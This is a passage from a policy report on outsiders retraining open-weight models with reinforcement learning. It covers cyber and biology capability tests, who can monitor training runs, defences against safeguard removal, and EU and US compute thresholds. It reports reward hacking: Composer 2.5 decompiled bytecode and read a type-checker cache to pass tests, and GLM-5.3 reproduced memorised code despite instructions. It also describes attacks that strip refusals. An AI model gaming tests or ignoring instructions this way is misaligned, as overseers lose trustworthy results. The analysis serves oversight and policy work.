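AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, and an open-weight model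 did so about three months later, though much less reliably.

K3 was also better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Much of K3's score was for partial progress. It never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading US models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

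The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 improved on GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one of the company's test suites, but K3 had no verified successes on a harder set.

For an attacker or a legitimate trainer, one successful attempt in ten is much more useful than none. If K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is 10%, a group of 16 rollouts has an 81% chance of containing at least one success that RL can reinforce. However, ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could be below 1% or above 40%.

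Long attempts are also expensive. AISI put the cost of one full-length run on a simulated network at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Ten thousand such runs would cost about $460,000 with GLM-5.2 and $12,000 with V4-Pro, not counting weight updates. V4-Pro is cheaper but got less far, so more of its runs would contribute nothing to training.

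### GLM-5.3 and the size of the lag

Z.AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench and counted 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, nearly matching the 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from four months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and ran the tests itself, so independent results matter.

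Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that researchers planted in open-source software. Irregular found that code memorised from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. GLM-5.3 also repeated memorised code when the instructions explicitly prohibited it.

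RL on tasks that use open-source code may therefore reinforce the model's memory of the original code, or its habit of ignoring instructions, instead of improving its ability to find new flaws.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines several cyber tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about where the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. The difference from Anthropic's ExploitBench result shows that a model can be much closer to the frontier on one test than across the whole field.

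Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general AI ability has averaged four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at about three months. So the general lag did not shrink over that period, although AISI found that the cyber lag did.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more the newest closed models can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. With their safeguards off, the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

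Still, open-weight models are improving so quickly that an outsider who wants a more capable hacking model may gain as much by waiting for the next release as by training the current one. Kimi K3 came out about a month after GLM-5.2 and scored 8 points higher on ExploitBench. Foundation AI's RL stage added 6 to 10 points on much easier tests. An outsider who waits can also train the new model.

### From scores to harm

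In cybersecurity, the model can carry out much of the attack itself, so a high score reflects practical ability fairly closely. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Simulated networks are less realistic tests. One of them, The Last Ones, has no staff defending it, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers deliberately included.

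In biology, a person has to do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with that work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, which researchers commonly use to deliver genes.

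The main outcome was completing three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models gave no detectable advantage, although they scored well on biology tests and the researchers had arranged access without safety classifiers. One of the models was o3, which gpt-oss roughly matched on SecureBio's tests after OpenAI's hazardous training.

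The other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

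The participants' records suggest why models with good test scores did not help them more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

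Because so few participants succeeded, the main result is weak evidence that AI has no effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the low completion rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was also easier than a real project would be for someone starting alone, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to join their separate tasks into one process. On the other hand, the models date from mid-2025, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and none of the models had extra training for this kind of laboratory work. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

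## Who can monitor a training run after release

While Cursor was training Composer 2.5 with RL, the model learned to cheat on some synthetic tasks, including ones where it had to rebuild a deleted feature so that the tests passed. Cursor reports that in one case the model found a leftover cache from a type checker, a program that checks whether parts of a codebase exchange the right kinds of data. It worked out the cache's file format and recovered the deleted function's signature, which lists its inputs and outputs. In another case it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, and reconstructed the interface of a third-party library.

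Code written with this help can pass the tests, so the reward alone would not distinguish it from honest work. Cursor says it found and diagnosed the problem with "agentic monitoring tools", which presumably means AI agents that read through rollouts. Cursor doesn't say how often the model cheated or when it began. The tricks also took skills that security researchers and attackers use, such as decompiling software and working out undocumented file formats, so anyone reading these rollouts would have learned about the model's abilities as well as flaws in the tasks.

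Cursor's account describes no role for Moonshot AI, which trained the underlying model, Kimi K2.5. In a statement about the earlier Composer 2, which Willison reproduces, Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Such a partnership could include sharing training records, but the statement doesn't mention this.

Cursor also restricted what its models could do during training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, all internet traffic from a training environment passes through a service called Anygress, which applies detailed rules to each request and removes sensitive headers (accompanying fields that can contain access keys). Cursor installs a security certificate on each virtual machine at startup and redirects the machine's connections to Anygress, so programs on the machine need no special settings. Cursor did this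 to make the environments realistic, but it should also make the filter harder for a model to bypass.

Cursor can save a machine's files and memory after a rollout for later inspection. It also tests checkpoints during training, using a fixed copy of its own product. Outsiders can't do either unless Cursor gives them access.

### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | When | What it can stop |
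|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its own training and tests, then public versions of the model and anything trainers choose to share | Mostly before release | The release, and later downloads from its own pages, but not the use of existing copies |
| Outside trainer | Tasks, rewards, rollouts and checkpoints | Throughout the run | The run, the model's internet access during it, and the release of the result |
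| Training host | The parts of the run that use its machines | During the run | The customer's access to the service, but not the use of weights the customer has downloaded |
| Model-sharing site | The weights, their description and the number of downloads | After the run, if the trainer publishes the weights | Further downloads from the site |
| Independent evaluator | The finished model, and any checkpoints or records the trainer provides | Usually after the run | Nothing, unless a law or contract gives it that power |

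A model-sharing site such as Hugging Face gets involved only after a model has been trained. It can remove a model that someone has trained for harmful purposes, and Casper and colleagues note that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, although existing copies remain in use. But someone has to test the model to find out what it learned during RL, because the weights alone don't show this. The site may also struggle to establish who made which changes, because open-weight models often go through several rounds of modification in different countries. It also never receives models whose developers keep the weights private, as Cursor has done with Composer 2.5.

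Independent evaluators can learn more if they have the weights from before and after training. They can run the same tests on both versions, remove refusals from both, and retrain either one. An evaluator using Composer 2.5 through Cursor's product might notice that the model tends to decompile code, but could not find out which training tasks had rewarded it.

The British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights, when a bad result could still have influenced the release. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 after its weights were public, so the results could inform people about the model but could not affect its release.

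### Training hosts

How much a training host can see depends on how the trainer divides the work. For Composer 2, Cursor updated the weights on its own cluster and hired Fireworks AI to generate the rollouts. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the weight changes to shared cloud storage, and Fireworks' machines downloaded them and rebuilt the current model. The changes were only a few gigabytes, even though the model has about a trillion parameters.

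Fireworks therefore had every version of the weights that it used for rollouts, and its machines generated the model's outputs, so it could technically have read rollouts or tested a checkpoint. But Cursor ran the tool calls on its own virtual machines and also handled the scoring, so Fireworks would have seen the model's attempts without necessarily knowing which ones succeeded.

Fireworks AI handled more of the work on Harvey's Tenet. It says its platform combines training and serving, so a customer can test a promising checkpoint while training continues and then deploy it there. One host can therefore follow a model from its first update to its use by customers. Fireworks presents this combination as a way to keep training stable and make deployment easier, and its account of the Tenet run doesn't mention any checks for dangerous capabilities.

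Tinker, the training service from Thinking Machines Lab, also runs on clusters that the company operates, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It handles scheduling, GPU allocation and checkpoints, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). *Fine-Tuning Simplified* notes that customers control their own training algorithms. The company may therefore hold the checkpoints without knowing what the customer is rewarding the model for.

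Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) gives the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor how customers use the service, including their datasets, prompts and model outputs, through automated or manual review. The company can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's activity endangers a third party's security or breaks its rules, which prohibit unlawful, fraudulent and otherwise harmful uses. The terms don't require the company to test whether training has made a model more dangerous, and a large customer can negotiate a separate agreement that overrides them.

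Thinking Machines Lab's terms also treat customers' confidential datasets as protected information, which it may disclose when a law or court order requires it. If its staff noticed a worrying capability gain in someone else's open-weight model, they might not be free to send the evidence to the model's developer.

Customers can also download the modified weights of certain open models. The company normally gives departing customers 30 days to collect their files, but not customers it removed for breaking the rules. Those customers would still lose little if they had been saving checkpoints elsewhere.

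People who train on their own hardware avoid these checks, as do people who rent bare GPUs and install free software such as verl. The rental company knows who is paying and for how long, but it doesn't operate the training software and can't readily see the rollouts or rewards. TinyZero needed only two GPUs, so small runs can easily escape notice. Training a trillion-parameter model takes a large cluster and specialised engineering, so a host is more useful to the trainer. Hosts are therefore best placed to monitor some of the largest runs, although a rich company can build its own cluster.

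Occasionally the host of a training run is also the model's original developer. When a customer trains Inkling on Tinker, for example, Thinking Machines Lab can see the run. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls access. Thinking Machines Lab planned to release Inkling 2 Small this way. Once the weights are public, a trainer who wants privacy can train the model elsewhere.

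After release, the developer relies mainly on its licence. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers modified versions of its models as well as the originals. It prohibits using them to help make mass-casualty weapons or cyberweapons, and removing safeguards for that purpose. Companies that build products on the models must tell users about any material risks they know of. But the policy doesn't require them to look for such risks during training or report new capabilities to Thinking Machines Lab. The lab can't enforce its rules against a private run it doesn't know about.

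### Filtering the pretraining data

Before release, a developer can try to make a model harder to misuse, whoever trains it later, for example by keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They flagged the roughly 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained enough terms from a list related to biological threats. Their strongest filter discarded all the flagged documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

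The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with the best existing post-training defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

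Ten thousand steps offers limited protection, because each attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, or roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would add very little cost. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, and note that the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to create. None of their defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with giving the model the relevant text.

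These attacks did not include RL. O'Brien and colleagues also measured knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions, on models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Their results are weak evidence about an agent that can search for information and act on it.

Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive security. A developer that removed everything an attacker might find useful would probably get a worse coding model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) accepts that dual-use information is difficult to filter, but still considers filtering the safer option because available post-training safeguards are so weak.

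### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers can also train a model so that later attempts to remove its safeguards fail or damage it, but such defences have performed poorly so far. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of a Llama model with added defences. They tried nine kinds of attack, with 40 settings for each attack on each model, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack that lowered its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

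None of the nine attacks used RL. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Token Buncher* and found that, with the same amount of compute, RL was more effective than supervised training at breaking a model's safeguards and reduced the model's general abilities by 25.2% less. Two earlier defences, designed with supervised training in mind, lowered the models' harmfulness scores after RL by only 2.7% and 10.1%. The team's own defence, TokenBuncher, lowered them by an average of 52.4% across three models and four RL algorithms, and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about 0.3%.

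TokenBuncher takes advantage of RL's need for variety. The researchers measure variety at each token by its entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the model assigns to each next token $v$. If only two tokens are possible, the entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%. Before releasing the model, the developer uses RL to reduce the entropy of its responses to harmful requests. An attacker who samples 16 responses to such a request should then get 16 very similar refusals, which receive about the same reward and so give the algorithm almost nothing to learn from. A second component adds small random disturbances that grow as training moves the model towards unlikely tokens, which makes the model less competent if the attacker persists.

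TokenBuncher is the most relevant defence against downstream RL, but its developers, Feng and colleagues, did the testing themselves. Hossain and colleagues note that defences have often appeared to withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning in their developers' tests, while the best result in tests by others is several hundred steps. Feng and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't afford continued pretraining, which Cursor could. If the attacker starts with supervised training, TokenBuncher has to be combined with another defence.

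TokenBuncher is also designed to preserve a model's ability to learn from ordinary tasks, since few people would want the model otherwise. It therefore offers little protection against capability gains from training that looks harmless. For example, it isn't designed to stop a model from getting better at finding security flaws when a company trains it on thousands of difficult debugging tasks.

Ordinary RL may weaken safeguards by accident. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to answer harmless questions by searching still refused harmful requests in normal use, but made far more harmful searches when a simple prompt got them to search before refusing. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports instead that RL with verifiable rewards improved reasoning without weakening safeguards.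 A trainer can't assume either result will hold for new tasks, and so needs to test the model before and after training.

### The case for leaving it to the original developer

One argument for making the original developer responsible is that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, so a developer that tests its model thoroughly, including after adversarial training, should already know about most of the danger. The argument is good for knowledge, which models acquire mainly in pretraining, and for small projects such as INTELLECT-2, whose RL barely changed the model's scores. It is weaker for the largest outside projects. Cursor estimates that its own training accounted for most of the compute that went into Composer 2.5. Moonshot AI, the original developer, could not have measured the result of that training before it happened, and a developer can only test the kinds of training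 it thinks to try before release.

Developers also have expertise that few outside trainers have. OpenAI could simulate a capable attacker on gpt-oss because it already had the staff and the RL software. But a developer can use its expertise to monitor a run only if it has access to the run. Anthropic had full access to its own training and still noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's reward hacking late, and a developer with no access would do worse, however skilled its staff. Many developers also don't seem to use the expertise they have, since few have published tests of adversarial fine-tuning.

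The strongest argument for this view is that malicious trainers will not report themselves. A rule requiring every trainer to monitor its runs would mostly affect honest ones, while an attacker could work privately on rented GPUs. The developer's decisions before release therefore matter more against attackers than anything done afterwards. If pre-release tests show that modest retraining would make a model seriously dangerous, the developer can withhold the weights, whereas nobody else can compensate for a decision to publish them.

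Dangerous gains can also come from a trainer with no malicious intent. The biology start-up in METR's example is honest and has no reason to hide, but the original developer could not test the start-up's retrained model without the new weights.

### The case for sharing it

The main argument for involving outside trainers is that only they see the whole run. A higher test score would not have revealed Composer 2.5's use of the type-checking cache, for example. Some remedies can also be applied only during training, by whoever runs it. Yang and colleagues restored the safety of their search models by adding a penalty to the reward, which increased GPU use by only 0.3%.

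A trainer who can detect a problem may still not look for it. Reward hacking makes a coding model worse and wastes money, so Cursor had a commercial reason to find it. If training made the model better at breaking into computer systems, that wouldn't hurt Cursor's business and might even help it fix customers' security flaws. Cursor's published results for Composer 2 and 2.5 include no test for this ability. Trainers who monitor only for their own interests will therefore tend to catch product flaws more reliably than dangerous capabilities.

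Large gains strengthen the case for sharing, but they are far from universal. Composer 2.5 improved substantially on command-line tasks, while some mathematics models in the early reproductions barely improved. It makes little sense to treat every fine-tuning project as if it might produce a dangerous agent.

Publication is a better reason for extra care, because a company that publishes its trained weights gives up control of them, as the original developer did. Suppose three companies train an open-weight model in turn, each starting from the version the previous company published and raising its score on a hacking test by 5 points. Each can truthfully report a small gain, although the last model scores 15 points higher than the original release. Each company should therefore compare its model with the original release as well as with the version it started from.

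### The burden on small trainers

Monitoring the $4,500 DeepScaleR run at OpenAI's rate, about a fifth of the compute being monitored, would have cost about $900, excluding staff time and the work of building the monitor. A student or small laboratory might be able to afford that, but might see little reason to spend it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to solve competition mathematics.

Fixed tests take up an even larger share of the budget for cheap runs. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at a simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, more than the entire TinyZero run. Ten attempts would cost $460. A smaller model would be cheaper to test but very unlikely to succeed. For Tenet, $460 would be less than 0.1% of the computing bill if its roughly 216,000 GPU-hours cost $3 each. A full adversarial training test like OpenAI's would cost far more and would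 be reasonable only for a few of the largest or most sensitive projects.

Compute alone is a poor way to decide who should test for hazards. INTELLECT-2 used a lot of compute to gain about 2 points in mathematics, while a smaller run on security or virology tasks might deserve more attention. A sensible rule would also consider the starting model's ability, the subject of the training and whether the trainer plans to publish the weights. Under such a rule, TinyZero would need no hazard testing. A company that trained a trillion-parameter model on long coding tasks would need to test the model's hacking ability before and after training, with refusals removed from both versions.

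Original developers could make monitoring much less work for outside trainers by publishing more about the starting model. If Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's scores on standard hazard tests, measured without refusals, along with the harness, the number of attempts and any odd behaviour it had noticed in training, outside trainers would only have to test their own version. They would also have a fairer baseline than they could get from a single attempt in an unfamiliar harness.

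Training hosts could also help, since they already hold many of their customers' checkpoints. They could run the same short set of tests on all the larger models, which would spread the cost of developing the tests. Their contracts would have to allow this and specify who receives a worrying result. Customers who objected could switch hosts or train privately, but honest companies without the staff to run their own tests would have less reason to leave, especially if the service included testing.

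## What laws and licences require of those who modify a model

Outside trainers and training hosts could test for dangerous gains, but few will pay for tests their customers don't want unless a law or contract requires them. The European Union (EU) has written specific rules for people who modify someone else's model. These rules depend mainly on how much computing power the modification takes.

### The EU's one-third threshold

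The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name, whether or not it charges. The Act doesn't state when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, gave its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

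The Commission measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", such as a risk of large-scale harm to public health or security. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

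Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission compares two amounts of compute:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

The threshold is relative because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Training a model ten times as large on the same data takes about ten times as much compute, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

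A trainer may not know how much compute the original developer used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources in the documentation that providers keep for the authorities, but not in the information they give to companies building on a model. If the trainer can't reasonably be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it doesn't.

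This fallback is stricter than the ordinary rule if the original model's training compute exceeded the level on which the fallback is based. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an ordinary threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, 30 times the fallback. Trainers who want to stay below the threshold therefore have a reason to find out or estimate how much compute the original model took.

The fallback for systemic-risk models would also change if the Commission revised the 10²⁵ compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

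### What a new provider has to do

A modifier who becomes a provider of a model without systemic risk has fairly light duties, which cover only the modification. It must document the changes for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the data it added. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The documentation must describe how the provider tested the model, but none of these duties requires a test for hacking or biological skills. If the modifier releases its version under a licence that qualifies as free and open-source, only the duties on the copyright policy and data summary apply.

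The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and an open-source licence does not exempt the new provider. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Trainers usually budget their compute in advance, so the notification may be due before training ends. The guidelines also call for continuous assessment throughout a model's life. For a large RL run on a systemic-risk model, this comes close to a legal duty to monitor the run, although the guidelines don't specify how often to test checkpoints or whether to read rollouts.

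Modification might also turn an ordinary model into one with systemic risk, because the compute used to produce the existing weights counts towards the new model's total. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the modification takes 5 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, although neither stage does so alone.

These duties apply only to models that are supplied in the course of a commercial activity, used internally to provide a service to others, or used internally in ways that affect people's rights. Someone who privately trains a model to attack computer systems would break other laws, but would not normally be a provider.

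Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In October it was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese (Arab 48, 2026, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*). A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July, postponed duties for some high-risk systems, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no changes for those who modify models.

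### Applying the threshold to real runs

A Cursor executive has said that about a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor therefore added about three times the base model's compute, which is about nine times the one-third threshold. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added 85% of the compute, which is 17 times the threshold. These figures are calculated from the company's own statements, and no authority has ruled that Cursor is a provider.

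The Commission published its guidelines eight months before Composer 2 came out. At the time, it thought few modifications would meet the criterion, which it described as mainly forward-looking.

Most other outside runs fall well short:

| Training | Compute for the modification | Threshold | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | About 5.7 times the original | One third of the original | 17 times |
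| Composer 2 | 3 times the original | One third of the original | 9 times |
| Tenet | About 8 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (fallback) | About a quarter |
| DeepSeek-R1's post-training | About 5% of the base model's cost | One third of the original | About a seventh |
| DeepScaleR | At most 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP (fallback) | About an eighth |

The Tenet figure assumes that Kimi K3 has systemic risk and that each of Harvey's GPUs averaged 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is high for RL. The DeepScaleR figure is an upper limit because it assumes the GPUs always ran at their maximum speed. The R1 row is included only to show the scale, since the rule covers outsiders and DeepSeek was modifying its own model.

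It is less clear how to count the compute used for rollouts. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it uses a broader total that includes compute for generating private training data, even data the trainer later discards. RL rollouts seem to count as such data. Generating INTELLECT-2's rollouts took about 4.5 times as much compute as training on them, so including them would make the run's compute total 5.5 times as large.

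Composer 2 would probably pass the threshold either way. If Cursor spent all its compute on RL in the same proportions as INTELLECT-2, and only the weight updates count, the modification would still come to 3/5.5, or about 55%, of the original compute. However, Cursor hasn't explained exactly what its estimate includes, and a real assessment would need records from both Cursor and Moonshot AI.

### California and New York

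California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

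New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the act's definition of a frontier model now follows California's almost word for word. The original version also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amendment removed that clause. A trainer who produces a strong model by distillation is therefore not covered unless the new model itself passes the compute threshold.

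Because earlier and later training count together, someone who trains a frontier model a little further seems to produce another frontier model. But the duties fall on frontier developers, and that person may not be one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This most naturally means that the trainer must use that much itself, but it could also mean that anyone who starts from existing weights uses the compute that went into them.

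The difference could matter for a company like Harvey. If Kimi K3 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, Tenet would be a frontier model. Harvey's own training used less than 1% of that amount, so Harvey would be a frontier developer only under the broader reading.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was clearer on this point. It had a separate category for models made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

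Under the RAISE Act, every frontier developer must publish a short report, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions, when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

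In both states, only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries of the results. New York counts the revenue of affiliated companies toward that threshold. Each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. The New York State Senate text sets civil penalties only for large developers, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

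These thresholds leave out nearly every outside trainer discussed. TinyZero and DeepScaleR used tiny fractions of 10²⁶ operations, and even Composer 2 was probably below that level. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. If Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5's 32 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for R1's base model, it used about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If Cursor then added three times as much compute, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵. On those assumptions, Composer 2 would narrowly exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold but reach only about a ninth of the American one. SpaceX's purchase of the company behind Cursor could bring that company over the revenue threshold, but it would still need to meet the compute threshold.

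New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. A small company could pass the compute threshold and still have to file only the short report and incident notices. California's legislature recognised part of this gap in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025).

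In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that seeks to limit the enforcement of state laws in this area and directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*.

### Whether compute is the right trigger for RL

The amount of compute in an RL run is a poor guide to what the model learned. By their developers' figures, INTELLECT-2's two weeks of training added about 2 points on AIME 2024, while the $4,500 DeepScaleR run added about 14 (8 in an independent retest). A similar difference in hacking skills would matter more, and compute would be no better a guide to it. A legal threshold based on compute could therefore apply to a large company that trains a model to write shorter emails but not to a small team that trains one to exploit software.

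Under the EU's relative threshold, an outsider could use almost 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and still not become a provider. That is more than three times the compute at which the EU presumes that a model trained from scratch has systemic risk. The strongest open-weight models, which are the most worrying starting points for hazardous training, will often have the highest thresholds.

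Trainers can also divide the work. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original model's compute, the last version has had 90% more training compute than the original, but apparently none of the companies becomes a provider. This can happen without any of them intending to avoid the law.

Under the European Commission's principle, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third threshold is only indicative. A regulator might therefore argue that a small training run qualifies if it greatly improves a model's hacking ability. But the Commission's own FAQ describes the threshold as the specific point at which a modifier becomes a provider, so a trainer would have a reasonable defence. Without a ruling, small trainers are unlikely to assume that the rule applies to them.

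*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's research centre, defends compute as the best measure available before a model's deployment. A developer can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can check it. It also tends to rise with cost, so the rules fall mainly on organisations that can afford to comply. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track whether models have reached a particular capability level. They also warn that the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data and computation after pretraining.

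Their argument is stronger for pretraining than for downstream RL. Pretraining improves a model at a wide range of tasks, so the size of a pretraining run is some indication of the model's overall capability. RL can concentrate on one skill, and a threshold low enough to catch every small hazardous run would also catch thousands of harmless ones.

### Other possible triggers

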